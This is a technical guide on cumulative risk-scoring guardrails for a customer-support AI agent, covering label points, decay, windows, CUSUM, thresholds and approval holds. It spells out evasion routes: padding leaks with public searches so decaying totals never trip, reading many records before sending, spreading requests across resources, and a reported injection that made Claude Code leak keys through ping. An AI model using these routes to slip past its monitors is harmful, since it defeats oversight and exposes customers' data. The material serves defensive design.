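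### Turning labels into points

A label shows how sensitive the data is but not how much of it the agent has read. An agent that reads forty customers' records once each can leak forty people's data, so a good formula should score it higher than an agent that reads one customer's record forty times, which can leak only one person's.

The table shows only the points that come from the label. Each method is used alone, confidential data is worth 3 points, and the agent sends one email after the reads. The last column covers an agent that gets all forty records from a single query.

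| Method | One record, forty times | Forty records, once each | Forty records, one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge per read | 120 | 120 | 3 |
| Charge per record returned | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Charge per distinct person | 3 | 120 | 120 |
| Charge at the external send | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Send's tool points doubled | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Adding a fixed number of points per read gives the confused agent and the dangerous one the same score. Adding points for each record returned prevents an agent from keeping its score low by making a single large query, but still penalises repeated reads. Only adding points per distinct person gives the right order in every column.

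The two methods that act on the send cause few false holds on internal work, because an agent that reads a lot and sends nothing gets no label points. They don't account for how many people's data the agent has read, though. Multiplying the email's 5 points by the number of people would fix this, giving 5 points for one person and 200 for forty. But every later email would be multiplied as well, so an agent that handled three customers in turn and emailed each one would get 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 points from the emails alone.

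Published designs rarely increase the risk score with quantity. The closest is *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), which rates creating one support ticket as low risk and creating 50 in a batch as medium. It requires approval only at high risk or above, so the batch runs without approval. *ClawSentry* (2026) scores the sensitivity of a call's target separately from the risk built up over the session, which helps a reviewer see what raised the total. But its session measure is based on recent high-risk decisions, so forty reads that each seem harmless may barely affect it.

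The support company should therefore add label points for each distinct person when the agent reads a record, and keep the flat 3 points for a send. It also has to change the tool points so that a repeated read adds nothing. Each read currently adds 2 points for the tool, so forty reads of one record would add 80 and pass the threshold regardless of the label formula.

With that change, the agent that reads one record forty times has 5 points, and its email raises the score to 13 and is sent. An agent that reads a different customer's record each time gets 5 points per customer. An email would raise its score to 18 after two customers and 23 after three, so the check holds the email long before the fortieth customer. The slow leak from the earlier example still reaches 22 at its second web request, because it involves two different people.

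Reading about the same person again should still add points if the new data is more sensitive. Each person the agent has read about therefore contributes the points for the most sensitive label read about them, and the label points from reads are the sum of these contributions. If an ordinary customer record is worth 3 points and restricted data, such as bank details, is worth 10, reading a customer's record adds 3 points, and reading the same customer's bank details later adds another 7.

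The method needs a reliable way to tell when records belong to the same person, such as a customer number. When a search returns forty names in free text without numbers, the check should count each record separately. The unit also depends on what the company wants to protect. Forty orders from one customer count as one person's data, while forty product designs count as forty secrets. Long documents need smaller units, such as pages, because otherwise a 300-page contract would add no more to the score than a one-line note.

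### When the label is wrong

An unlabelled secret adds no label points. Suppose an employee leaves a database password in a draft help page, and the search tool labels all help pages public. The agent finds the page (1 point) and emails the password to an attacker (5 points), for a total of 6 out of 20. Lowering the threshold would not help, since an ordinary reply to a customer scores more than 6.

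The score works better when the error affects many records. If every customer record were wrongly labelled public, each new customer would add 2 points instead of 5, and the email would add 5 instead of 8. The check would hold the email after eight customers instead of three, so the loss would be larger than intended but still limited.

A missing label is easier to handle than a wrong one, as long as the software doesn't treat a blank as "public". APPA marks results from unlabelled tools as "unknown". The agent can work with them freely, but when a sensitive send depends on one, an approved procedure has to supply a label or the send fails. This lets a company start using the guardrail before it has labelled every tool. It doesn't protect the password on the help page, which is labelled incorrectly, so pattern matching for keys and passwords is worth adding. Pattern matching misses paraphrases,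 but an attacker can use a password only in its exact form or in one they can decode.

### Data that needs a hold at any score

A running total suits data for which a company can tolerate small leaks. If leaking even one item would be unacceptable, that item needs a separate rule that holds any attempt to send it, regardless of the total.

Passwords and access keys belong in this group. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which an instruction hidden in a code file caused the agent to read keys from a settings file. The agent then leaked the keys through `ping`, a command that tests network connections, by including them in the address it looked up. Claude Code asked for approval before running many network commands, but not `ping`. A rule for credentials therefore must cover every command that can contact an outside system,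 as well as the files that contain the keys. SafeFlow applies a similar rule to all sensitive data, blocking any attempt to send it externally instead of adding points to a score.

Personal data needs a narrower rule. Surapani and colleagues give an example policy that forbids sending personal data to an external domain without explicit approval. Taken literally, that policy would hold every reply the support agent writes. The per-action rule on recipients fits better, as long as it also holds an email to one customer that contains another customer's data. Sending restricted data or data with an unknown label externally should also trigger a hold.

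Some actions should not be open to approval. *Agent-First Tool API*, which is designed for software that serves several client companies, blocks any operation that crosses from one client's data to another's, whatever the risk level.

Approving one transfer of sensitive data should not make the next one easier. In Agent libOS, a person's approval to send highly sensitive data covers one exact message to one recipient, and the data keeps its label afterwards. If the agent changes the message or the recipient, it needs a new approval.

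## Adding points up over time

A threshold of 20 works for the support agent as long as each session covers one ticket. If the agent takes a second ticket in the same session, the total starts at 19 and reaches 38 with the next ordinary reply, so the check holds that reply. The company can raise the threshold, drop earlier calls from the total, or start a new total for each ticket. Any of these changes would let more legitimate work through, but could also let a leak through.

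### Six ways to keep a total

An accumulation rule determines how the total changes after each call. In this table, p is the points for the current call.

| Rule | New total | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | old total + p | Nothing |
| Window | p + the points of the W − 1 calls before it | Every older call |
| Decaying sum | d × old total + p | A fixed share of the old total at each call |
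| Decaying maximum | the larger of p and d × old total | How often something happened |
| CUSUM | the larger of 0 and old total + p − k | k points at each call |
| Separate counters | one sum for each kind of risk, each with its own limit | How the risks combine |

As before, the check holds a guarded action if the new total would exceed the threshold.

The decay factor d is between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a call that added 10 points contributes 9 after the next call and about 3.5 after ten. A decaying maximum uses the same factor but never adds points from different calls. If an agent makes 200 web requests at 6 points each, the maximum stays at 6. The maximum stays high for a while after one serious event, but it cannot detect a leak spread across many low-scoring calls.

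CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", comes from industrial quality control, where inspectors use it to detect when a machine has drifted slightly off its setting. The designer sets k, the amount subtracted at each call, a little above the points that normal work adds, so only the excess builds up. The total cannot fall below zero, because a negative total from a long quiet period would offset the points from a later leak.

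Separate counters, such as those in RATION, make it easy to see which limit an agent has reached, but they don't catch an agent that stays just under every limit at once.

### A window and a decay in one system

*FinHarness* uses both a window and a decaying maximum. The window adds up the scores of the last five tool calls, each between 0 and 1, and compares the sum with a limit of 1.0. In the paper's example, an attacker presses a finance agent to approve an invoice for 20 million yuan. Each of the five steps scores only 0.22, so the sum is 0.88 after four steps and rises above the limit, to 1.10, after the fifth.

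Passing the limit moves the step from the cheaper judge, GPT-4o mini, to the stronger one, GPT-4o, but does not call a person. Either judge can block the step, allow it or return a warning to the agent. In the invoice example, the agent itself passed the case to a human after receiving the warning.

A needless trigger therefore only adds a call to a more expensive model. This matters because the window triggers often, sending 20.3% of the steps in legitimate cases and 19.8% of the steps in attacks to the stronger judge. If it had called a person instead, it would have interrupted legitimate work about as often as attacks.

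A window also never triggers if each step scores no more than the limit divided by the window's length, which here is 0.20. Reads normally score 0.10, so an agent could read indefinitely without triggering it. *FinHarness* describes a recorded failure of this kind, in which an attacker posed as a colleague and asked for executives' pay data, supposedly for an audit. The first attempt scored 0.22, and the agent retried several times because its calls lacked required arguments. It got the data at step six, and the window's total stayed under the limit for all ten recorded decisions.

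In another recorded failure, the window triggered a check by the stronger judge, but the judge approved two further changes to an audit record because the attacker had described them as corrections of a data-entry error. Even a good accumulation rule cannot make up for a poor check once it triggers. The designers set the window length and the limit in advance, based on the scale of the scores, and did not compare them with other values.

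The decaying maximum applies to the user's messages, so it is multiplied by 0.7 once per message instead of once per tool call. A weak signal of 0.30 falls to 0.21 after one quiet message, which is below the 0.25 at which the system warns the agent. If a message refers to something that does not exist, claims a test or debugging mode, or cites an invented approval code, the decay switches off for the rest of the session, so an attacker can't lower the score by waiting.

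This maximum also sets a minimum score for every tool call. A false reference scores 0.85 and switches off the decay, so two calls bring the window's total to at least 1.70, and every later step goes to the stronger judge. Pressure and false urgency also score 0.85, but their scores still decay, falling to 0.20 after four quiet messages.

### Five tickets in one session

Suppose the support agent handles five tickets in one session, and each involves six searches, one customer record and one email, for 19 points at the original values. With a plain sum, the total reaches 95 after the fifth reply, so the threshold has to be at least 95 for the agent to finish without triggering an approval.

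With that threshold, a leak that begins at the start of a session can take many records before the check stops it. Each stolen record adds 5 points when it is read and 6 when it is sent, so eight records add 88. The check holds the ninth web request, which would bring the total to 99. An attacker who reads first and sends everything in one request can take 17 records, for 91 points. With a plain sum, the check also holds the reply to the sixth ticket, even if that reply is ordinary.

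With a decay factor of 0.9, the totals at the five replies are 16.3, 23.3, 26.3, 27.6 and 28.2. Each ticket adds 16.3 points by its reply, and its eight calls reduce the previous total to 43% of its value, so the total levels off at 16.3 / (1 − 0.43), or about 28.6. With a threshold of 29, the agent can handle such tickets all day. The slow leak's total reaches 10.5, 19.0 and 25.9 at its first three web requests and would reach 31.5 at the fourth, so the check holds the leak after three records.

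In the next table, each rule has a threshold just high enough for the five tickets. The last column shows the result of applying the same threshold to a run of easier tickets, which need two searches instead of six.

| Rule | Threshold | Records lost before a hold | First easy reply held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 95 | 8 | Seventh |
| Window of 8 calls | 19 | 1 | Second |
| Decaying sum, d = 0.9 | 29 | 3 | Third |
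| Decaying maximum, d = 0.9 | 8 | No limit | None |
| CUSUM, k = 2.5 | 8 | 1 | Second |

The window and CUSUM lose the fewest records, but their thresholds are tuned very closely to the six-search ticket. Easy tickets involve fewer low-scoring searches, so they add more points per call, even though each ticket adds fewer points in total. As a result, every rule in the table that discards or decays old points and can still catch the leak penalises the agent for working efficiently. The decaying sum is a reasonable compromise for an agent whose work varies, though it would still need a higher threshold here.

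### What forgetting costs

Decay also lets an agent leak data indefinitely if it leaks slowly enough. If every call adds p points, the total S rises until decay removes as much as each call adds. Decay removes (1 − d) × S per call, so the total levels off at S = p / (1 − d). It never passes the threshold T if p is at most T × (1 − d), which is 29 × 0.1 = 2.9 points per call for the support agent.

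A leak on its own averages 5.5 points per call, well above that rate, but the attacker can lower the average by adding public searches. If the injected instruction tells the agent to run four searches before each theft, the average falls to 2.5 and the total never rises above 28.4, so the agent can send out one record every six calls without a hold. The leak then hardly stands out from an ordinary ticket, which averages 2.4 points per call. With three searches the average is 2.8, but the read and the send come together and push the total to about 31, which triggers a hold.

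CUSUM has the same weakness. It never triggers on a leak that averages k points per call or less, and four searches per record are again enough to keep the average that low. Adding searches doesn't help evade a plain sum, because each one brings the hold closer.

A worse problem arises when the agent reads first and sends later. Reads are not guarded, so the agent can read 200 customer records without a hold. The decaying total levels off at 50 however many records the agent reads. Nine public searches then bring the total down to 25.5, and a web request containing all 200 records raises it only to 28.9, so the request runs. Under CUSUM, the agent would need 331 searches to bring the total down far enough, because CUSUM removes a fixed number of points per call instead of a share of the total.

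The decaying score has dropped to a normal level while all 200 records are still in the agent's conversation history. Points for data should therefore not decay while the agent still has the data. A simple way to do this is to separately count the distinct customers whose records the agent has read since the software last cleared the history. A limit of ten would not interrupt the five tickets, but it would hold the request with 200 records and stop the diluted leak after ten customers.

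Decay can also undo a hold. The total is 28.3 just before the slow leak's fourth web request, which the check holds. If the agent can keep working, two public searches lower the total to 24.8, and the same request then passes with a new total of 28.3. The hold therefore has to stay in place until someone decides on it, even if the total falls.

*ClawSentry* has a more general defence against such retries. It records blocked actions for the whole session and compares each new call's action and target with that record. An agent that rewords the request or switches tools can still match the record. In a test on 60 cases with malicious add-on packages, the attacker's goal was reached in 12.7% of attacked runs with the full system and 19.3% without this memory. These cases were not slow leaks, but the result supports keeping a memory of refused actions alongside the score.

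### Forgetting by the clock

Points can also expire after a set time instead of a set number of calls. An agent then cannot make them expire sooner by running harmless searches, although an attacker who can wait still benefits.

*ClawSentry* measures session risk in two ways and uses the higher result. One is a count of high-risk events, which in its benchmark setting expire after 300 seconds. The other comes from three rules about frequency:

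- Ten calls to one tool within five seconds set the session risk to 2.
- Twenty calls to one tool within a minute set it to at least 1.
- Sixty calls in total within a minute also set it to at least 1.

The session risk then counts towards an overall score with a weight of 0.25. A burst of calls that sets the session risk to 2 adds 0.50, even if the calls are harmless. That alone equals the "medium" mark but is well below the "high" mark of 1.20.

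The frequency rules suit an agent that is stuck in a loop or copying files at full speed, but they have little effect on a slow, steady leak. An agent that spaced its calls evenly could read 19 customer records a minute and send each one in a web request without meeting any of the three conditions. That is 38 calls a minute and 1,140 records an hour. To catch this, the other parts of *ClawSentry* would have to recognise the individual calls as dangerous.

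### Whose total it is

The same calls can belong to a session, a task, an agent, a user and a resource such as a database, so the designer has to decide which of these the total covers.

| Total kept for | Useful against | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session | A leak in one conversation | A new session starts from zero |
| Task | A leak during one ticket | The attacker can open many tickets |
| Agent | A leak spread over many sessions | Unrelated work adds to the same total |
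| User | One person opening many sessions | An attacker can act through other users' sessions |
| Resource | Several agents emptying one database | Busy but honest agents share a limit |

Keeping a separate total for each ticket solves the support agent's five-ticket problem without any decay. Each total starts at zero, so a plain sum with a threshold of 20 works again. The ticketing system has to control when a new ticket begins, because otherwise an injected instruction could trigger one and reset the total.

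When the software resets the total, it also has to clear the conversation history. Otherwise, the agent can read 200 records during one ticket and send them all during the next for 6 points. Clearing the history removes the records, so the high-water mark can safely return to "public". Anything the agent saves to memory has to keep its label.

An attacker can still take two records per ticket, so fifty malicious tickets could leak a hundred records. The company therefore also needs a longer-lived total, and the customer database is the natural place to keep it. Agents that can't divide their work into tickets, such as a coding agent that works on one project all day, have a greater need for a decaying sum.

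### When one total mixes unrelated work

Fernandez found that keeping a total per agent caused false denials. The second version of the protocol's scoring added 20 points to a request if the agent had made more than ten requests of any kind in the past minute. In the test, an agent read public data 11 times, scoring 0 each time, and then requested a money transfer on a sensitive account. Such a request normally scores 50 and goes to a person for approval, but the earlier reads raised its score to 70 and the software refused it.

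The third version counts requests separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource. A capability is a kind of action, such as reading data or transferring money. In the same test, the transfer's score stayed at 50. Eleven repeated transfers on the same account still reached a score of 85, so the narrower count did not weaken the rule against repetition.

Some effects still extend across all of an agent's work. Three refusals within ten minutes block every request from that agent for five minutes and add 15 points to each of its requests for a day. Fernandez simulated an attack and checked the agent again an hour later. A weather lookup and a profile read still ran, at 15 and 30 points, but an audit function that had scored 60 and needed approval now scored 75, too high to be approved. Fernandez considers this tightening deliberate. At a company, one injected message can therefore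 disrupt an employee's legitimate work for the rest of the day.

Narrow totals have the opposite weakness, because an agent can spread its requests over many of them. Fernandez repeated an identical transfer request, and the score rose from 55 to 70 at the fourth attempt. The score stayed at 55 for all ten requests when each named a slightly different account. A person still had to approve those ten, since the limit for running without approval is 39. Requests that started within that limit would have run every time.

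This matters for the support agent because each customer's record could count as a separate resource. Two hundred reads would then produce 200 totals of one read each. The resource has to be the whole customer database so that all the reads count toward one total.

### Several agents and one resource

Fernandez also tested what happens when several agents make the same payment-type request on one shared account. The test lowered the limits on repetition so they would take effect quickly. Each agent's first two requests scored 35 and ran, its third scored 50 and went to a person, and the software refused its fourth, which scored 70. With one, two, three and five agents, the number of requests that ran without approval was always twice the number of agents, whether the agents took turns or each finished before the next began.

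Fernandez presents this result as reassuring, because coordination gives the agents nothing beyond their separate allowances. But an attacker who can start more agents can multiply the loss. If the support company runs 50 copies of its agent and each can leak two records, an attacker who reaches all of them can take 100. Fernandez suggests adding up refusals across all agents that use a resource, and warns that this could cause false alarms when many legitimate agents are active. To catch data leaks, the shared total also has to include calls that the check allowed, because the whole leak may consist of them.

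A shared total also has to handle calls that arrive at the same time. Suppose the threshold is 20 and the total is 10 after two reads. Two web requests worth 6 points each arrive together, and the check adds each one separately to the old total. It gets 16 both times, so both requests run and the real total becomes 22. The check must therefore read the total, decide and write the new total as one uninterrupted operation.

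Fernandez tested this with five workers that repeated the same request in parallel. A lock made the software evaluate the requests one at a time, and the five workers together got no more requests through than a single worker had. Keeping the state in a separate Redis database slowed the system from about 376,000 requests a second to about 4,200, which is still ample for agents that spend seconds waiting for a language model.

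### A surcharge is not a running total

The protocol keeps a record of earlier requests but does not add up their points. Instead, it adds a fixed number of extra points to the current request if certain things have happened recently. These extra points are capped, so a call with a low starting score can stay below the approval limit however often the agent repeats it.

Fernandez gives two different maximums for the anomaly term. The maximum is 30 points in the summary of the formula, but the surcharges in the detailed rules add up to 50. Those rules add 20 points for more than ten matching requests in a minute, 15 for at least three in five minutes, and 15 for at least three refusals in a day. Repetition alone can trigger only the first two, for a total of 35. A read of public data starts at 0, so repeating it can raise its score to at most 30 or 35, depending on which maximum applies. Both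 are below 40, so the read runs without approval.

The separate history factor could change that, because its 15 points for unusual frequency would raise the repeated read's score to 45 or 50 and send it to a person. But these points appear to depend on flags that other software attaches to the request, and the protocol's tests of repeated requests do not apply the points. A company that relies on the history factor has to make sure that something sets the flags.

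Sensitive data needs this protection, though public data may not. A sensitive read starts at 15 points. If an agent makes ten such reads a minute from one database, only the five-minute rule applies, and each read scores 30. Without the history flags, the agent can read 600 records an hour this way without approval. In the support agent's plain sum, 600 records from different customers would add 3,000 points, and the check would hold the next attempt to send anything out.

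## Choosing the threshold and keeping it right

The examples so far have taken the support agent's threshold of 20 as given. A company can set this threshold from the loss it can accept, the time its reviewers have, the agent's normal work or a statistical guarantee. Each method needs different information, and the methods can give very different thresholds for the same agent.

| Starting point | What it needs | What it assumes |
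|---|---|---|
| Tolerable loss | The largest acceptable loss per session | Every stolen record adds its points |
| Normal work | Logs of past sessions | Past sessions were clean and resemble future ones |
| Reviewers' time | Session numbers and minutes per review | Reviewers decide correctly in that time |
| Statistical guarantee | Past sessions that someone has checked for failures | Future sessions come from the same mix |

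### The loss a company can accept

If the score is a plain sum, the threshold limits how many records can be stolen one at a time before a hold. Each stolen record adds 11 points, 5 for the read and 6 for the web request, so the limit is the threshold divided by 11, rounded down. A threshold of 20 allows one record, and a threshold of 33 allows three.

If the attacker batches n records into a single request, the request runs when 5n + 6 ≤ T, where T is the threshold, so the largest loss is (T − 6) / 5 records, rounded down. The company should plan for this larger figure. The last column of the next table covers an ordinary ticket, which adds 13 points for one record and one email, plus 1 point for each search.

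| Threshold | Lost one at a time | Lost in one request | Searches possible before an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | The check holds every reply |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 17 |

Suppose the company could survive losing 100 records in a day and thinks an attacker might reach 50 sessions before anyone noticed. It can then accept losing two records per session, and 20 is the highest threshold that keeps losses within that limit. If it could not accept losing even one record, no threshold would let the agent answer customers without approval.

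This method needs no logs, so a company can use it before the agent has done any work. But the result depends on accurate points, and a mislabeled record adds too few. The formulas also don't work for a decaying sum.

### Limits from normal work

The tolerable loss gives no indication of how much legitimate work the check will hold. For that, the company needs a record of what the agent normally does. RATION, the system by Du and colleagues, builds its limits from such records in four steps:

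1. A language model sorts past requests into a few categories according to what the user wanted. For customer service, the categories include support inquiries, changes to orders and subscription management.
2. For each category, the software collects three numbers from every past run: all tool calls, calls that write or execute, and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and produces. A call counts as "write or execute" if it changes data or contacts an outside party.
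3. The software sets each limit at the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of past runs did not exceed. It always picks a value that occurred, so with 40 past runs the limit is the third highest. With fewer than 20, it is simply the highest.
4. When a new request arrives, a language model chooses its category, and the limits for that category apply.

Requests that match no category go into a fallback category, which permits every tool and uses the highest limit from any category for each of the three numbers. This avoids interrupting unfamiliar work, but it applies the loosest limits to the requests the company understands least. Du and colleagues assume that the user's request is trustworthy, but a support ticket comes from a stranger, who could word it to fit no category. The support company would do better to give unmatched tickets a low threshold.

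Three separate limits also produce more false holds than one. If each limit catches 5% of legitimate sessions, between 5% and 15% of them will exceed at least one limit, depending on how much the three groups overlap. A single points total avoids this. For each past session, the company would record the highest total at which the agent tried to send something out, then set the limit at the 95th percentile of those totals. Totals reached only by reading don't count, because the check never holds a read.

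Du and colleagues tested how much the choice of percentile matters on two benchmarks. They used the telecom part of DTap, a large collection of simulated workplaces, and AgentDyn, which has open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life.

| Limit | DTap Telecom: attack success | DTap Telecom: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack |
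|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 6.8% | 73.6% | 1.1% | 66.7% |
| 95th percentile | 6.4% | 72.7% | 1.4% | 63.3% |
| Maximum | 6.4% | 70.9% | 1.0% | 61.7% |

The attack success rates barely differ. When Du and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation five times at the default setting, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points on DTap Telecom and 0.3 on AgentDyn, so most of these gaps could be due to chance.

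The percentile still needs to be chosen carefully. RATION's other rules stop many attacks before a cumulative limit matters, and crossing a limit only prompts the agent to reconsider. That may be why the strictest limit did not reduce the number of completed tasks. If a person had to approve each crossing, a limit at the 80th percentile would interrupt at least one legitimate session in five.

The AgentDyn comparison may also be less informative than it looks. Completion rates in each of its three domains move in steps of five percentage points, which suggests 20 requests per domain. Du and colleagues built each set of limits from four-fifths of the requests, or about 16 per domain, spread over several categories. Unless they ran each request more than once, every category had fewer than 20 runs, so its 95th percentile was simply its maximum.

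Compared with one set of limits for the whole domain, separate limits for each category lowered attack success slightly, from 7.5% to 6.4% on DTap Telecom and from 2.1% to 1.4% on AgentDyn. A company with few logs can therefore start with one threshold for all tickets without losing much protection.

A percentile is less sensitive than the maximum to unnoticed leaks in the logs. A single leak's total may become the maximum, and the check would then allow another leak of the same size. The 95th percentile stays within the range of normal work as long as leaks make up less than 5% of the logs.

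### How many holds reviewers can handle

Suppose the support company handles 2,000 sessions a day and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. The check then holds about 100 legitimate sessions a day. If each is held once and each review takes two minutes, reviewers need 200 minutes a day. The company can also start from the review time it has. One hour a day is enough for 30 holds, or 1.5% of sessions, so it would set the threshold at the 98.5th percentile.

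Very few of those holds will be real. If one session in 10,000 contains a leak, the company has 0.2 leaks a day, or one every five days. A check that catches 90% of them produces 0.18 real holds a day and about 100 false ones, or roughly 550 false holds for each real one. A reviewer who approved everything would be right about 99.8% of the time.

A higher threshold reduces the workload but may miss more leaks. Suppose the 99th percentile catches 70% of leaks instead of 90%. Holds fall from 100 a day to 20, which saves 160 minutes of review a day, but the check misses an extra 0.04 leaks a day, or one every 25 days. Keeping the lower threshold takes about 67 hours of review for each additional leak caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak would do, which the data's owner can judge better than the engineer who sets the threshold.

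The leak rate and the catch rate are the least certain numbers in this calculation. A company that has never found a leak doesn't know whether leaks happen in one session in 10,000 or one in a million. The number of holds is much easier to predict, because it depends almost entirely on legitimate work.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average of some loss below a target. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies it to agents and scores the whole run, from the request through every tool call to the answer. Earlier uses often scored only the final answer, which can look fine even when the agent retrieved the wrong document or a tool returned an error.

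Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1 while the agent works. The scores combine into 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ), which rises with one very risky step or with many slightly risky ones. Five steps at 0.1 give about 0.41. The method then chooses the threshold from past runs:

1. A person or a reliable automatic test checks afterwards whether each of the n past runs failed.
2. For each possible threshold, the software counts the failed runs that scored at or below it. This count, F, is the number of failures the threshold would have let through.
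3. The software picks the highest threshold for which (F + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the target α.

The extra 1 allows for the next run failing too. With 199 past runs and a target of 8%, the threshold may let through at most 15 failures, because 16 / 200 = 0.08. The company could use its points total in place of the combined score, because the method only requires that raising the threshold never reduces the number of failures let through.

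The guarantee is that the next run has at most an α chance of both passing the check and being a failure. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, but the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping past and future runs would not change their joint probability.

When leaks are rare, this guarantee takes a lot of checking to be useful. The target covers all sessions, so if one session in 10,000 is a leak, a company with no guardrail already meets a target of 8%. Halving the leak rate requires a target of one in 20,000. Even if the threshold lets through none of the past leaks, 1 / (n + 1) is only that small with at least 19,999 checked sessions, which would take about 667 hours at two minutes each. The method is better suited to more common failures, such as replies that include personal data the customer didn't need.

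#### When the work changes

The guarantee also weakens if the agent's work changes after calibration, a change known as drift. Opoku and Banahene tested this with a simple agent that searched public text passages and sometimes used a counting tool. They made retrieval much harder in the second half of the test. A fixed threshold on a score for the whole run let through failures in 22.9% of runs, against a target of 8%. When the score covered only the final answer, the figure was 35.5%.

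The full method gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. It also calculates how many past runs effectively support the threshold, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each run. If there are 1,000 past runs but 50 of them share all the weight equally, the effective number is 50. This method let through failures in 5.5% of runs, which meets the target, but it stopped 86.4% of runs to do so. Under the paper's definition of risk, about 40% of the 13.6% that got through were failures.

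With drift, the guaranteed limit rises from α to α + L × D, where D is the distance between current runs and the weighted past runs, and L is how quickly the failure rate can change with that distance. Nobody knows either value exactly, so the company has to estimate both. In a separate audit, the median estimated margin for drift and limited data was 0.675. Adding that to the target of 0.08 gives a limit of about 75%, which guarantees very little. Opoku and Banahene sensibly treat a large margin as a warning to collect new data or stop more runs.

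Attackers create the same difficulty deliberately, since a new attack need not resemble any past session. As a guardrail against leaks, the method is therefore more useful for controlling everyday mistakes than for guaranteeing a limit on thefts.

### When the methods disagree

The tolerable loss should set the upper limit for the threshold, and the totals from normal work then show whether that limit is practical. Suppose the 95th percentile of the support agent's totals is 24, but the company can accept a loss of only two records, which requires a threshold of 20. Raising the threshold to 24 would let three records out, so changing the points is better. If public searches add nothing, an ordinary ticket scores only 13, and the company could lower the threshold to 15 and limit the loss to one record.

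Some companies will want different thresholds for different agents. Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol gives each agent an autonomy level from 0 to 4, which determines its limits. The limits already described, with approval needed above 39 and refusal above 69, apply to level 2. At level 0 the software refuses every request. The separate refusal limit saves reviewers from considering requests that nobody should approve.

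These numbers apply to single requests, so a company cannot copy them for a running total, which has no maximum. It can still raise its threshold in levels. A new support agent might start at 10, so that a person approves every reply, and later move to 15 and then 20. Each 5-point increase adds one record to the largest possible loss. Trusting an agent more doesn't make a stolen record less harmful, so the owner of the customer data should agree to each increase.

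### Starting without past data

A new agent has no logs, so the company has to base the first threshold on the loss it can tolerate. It can then run the check in a mode that records totals without holding anything, while a person sends the replies. The totals show what normal work looks like before the agent can send anything on its own.

A percentile estimated from a small number of sessions is imprecise. If the company sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of 100 sessions, the share of future sessions above it could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. At 2,000 sessions a day, that is between about 45 and 220 holds. If the company uses 1,000 sessions to set the threshold, the range narrows to roughly 75 to 130 holds a day. The company should plan its reviewers' time for the high end at first.

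Invented requests are another source of data. Du and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write requests from descriptions of the available tools and records. They discarded duplicates and requests that named nonexistent tools or records, and tested whether the expected tool calls worked. The agent then carried out the remaining requests, and RATION built its rules from those runs.

Attack success rose by less than one percentage point on all four benchmarks, but task completion without attacks fell on two. It dropped from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB, a benchmark of specialist agents such as financial analysts and system administrators. RATION also takes its list of permitted tools from these runs, so missing tools may have caused much of the loss. Invented requests are good enough for a first threshold, but the company should replace them with real sessions as soon as it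 can.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

A threshold can become wrong without anyone changing it. If a new version of the model searches two more help pages on every ticket, the check will hold almost every routine reply. New tasks have a similar effect. If the agent starts handling family accounts with three customer records each, reading the records adds 15 points and replying adds 8, for a total of 23 before any searches.

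If a new tool isn't in the point table and the software gives it 0 points, the agent can use it to read or send data without raising the total. Until someone has assessed the tool, the software should either block it or give it the highest point value in the table.

The company can catch most of these changes by replaying recent tickets on test data before it switches models or adds tools, and comparing the totals. Afterward, it should track the daily share of sessions with a hold and look at the totals for each type of ticket separately, because an average across all tickets can stay steady while one type gets much worse.

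When holds suddenly increase, someone should read a sample of the held sessions before raising the threshold, because an attack also increases holds. If the sessions are ordinary tickets with extra searches, the points or the threshold need to change.

Held sessions also distort the data for the next calibration. If reviewers refuse a send and the session ends, the session's recorded total may stay at or below the threshold. Resetting the threshold to the 95th percentile of such records would lower it and hold more legitimate work each time. The log should therefore include the total the session would have reached with the refused send. Confirmed leaks should stay out of the calculation.

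Opoku and Banahene also describe an alarm for failures that occur more often than the target allows. It keeps a running product that tends to grow when the observed risk is above the target. The alarm sounds when the product reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, so a 5% chance means the alarm sounds at 20. If the risk stays acceptable and the company sets up the calculation correctly, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole monitoring period, even if someone checks the alarm every day. The alarm needs a measure of failure for each run, which for leaks may mean regular manual checks.

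### When nothing reaches the threshold

A week without holds may mean that the agent is working safely or that the check is failing to detect risk. A software update could send some tool calls around the check, a fault in the labelling service could mark every record public, or a new session number for each call could keep resetting the total.

Fernandez proposes the Boundary Activation Rate, which tracks how often an agent's requests trigger the limits. In one experiment, the rate fell from 0.70 to 0.00 because controls earlier in the process removed the requests that the software would have refused. The software still followed all its rules, but nothing triggered its limits anymore. Fernandez calls this "deviation collapse".

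A low rate can mean either a quiet period or a broken check, so the protocol adds a counterfactual check, which tests whether the software would still stop hypothetical requests. The rate can also fall because someone who knows the scoring formula keeps every request under the limit. When Fernandez tested this, the live rate fell to 0.00 while the counterfactual rate was 1.00, so the limits still worked. A monitor that tracked changes in the rate gave a warning three batches of requests before the collapse.

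The way the company chose its threshold determines how worrying a hold rate of zero is. With 2,000 sessions a day and a threshold at the 95th percentile, the company expects about 100 holds a day, so a day with none almost certainly means something has broken or the work has changed. If the company based the threshold on the loss it can tolerate and ordinary tickets score well below it, weeks without a hold may be normal. The company then has to test the check directly, for example with a daily session that reads three invented customer records and attempts one web request to a test server. At the original point values and a threshold of 20, the check should hold that request every time.

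## Holding an action and asking for approval

A company that uses a cumulative score has to choose which calls the check may hold, who decides on them, what that person sees, and what happens to the total after an approval. Designers often leave the last choice unspecified, and a careless choice can remove most of the protection.

### Which calls to guard

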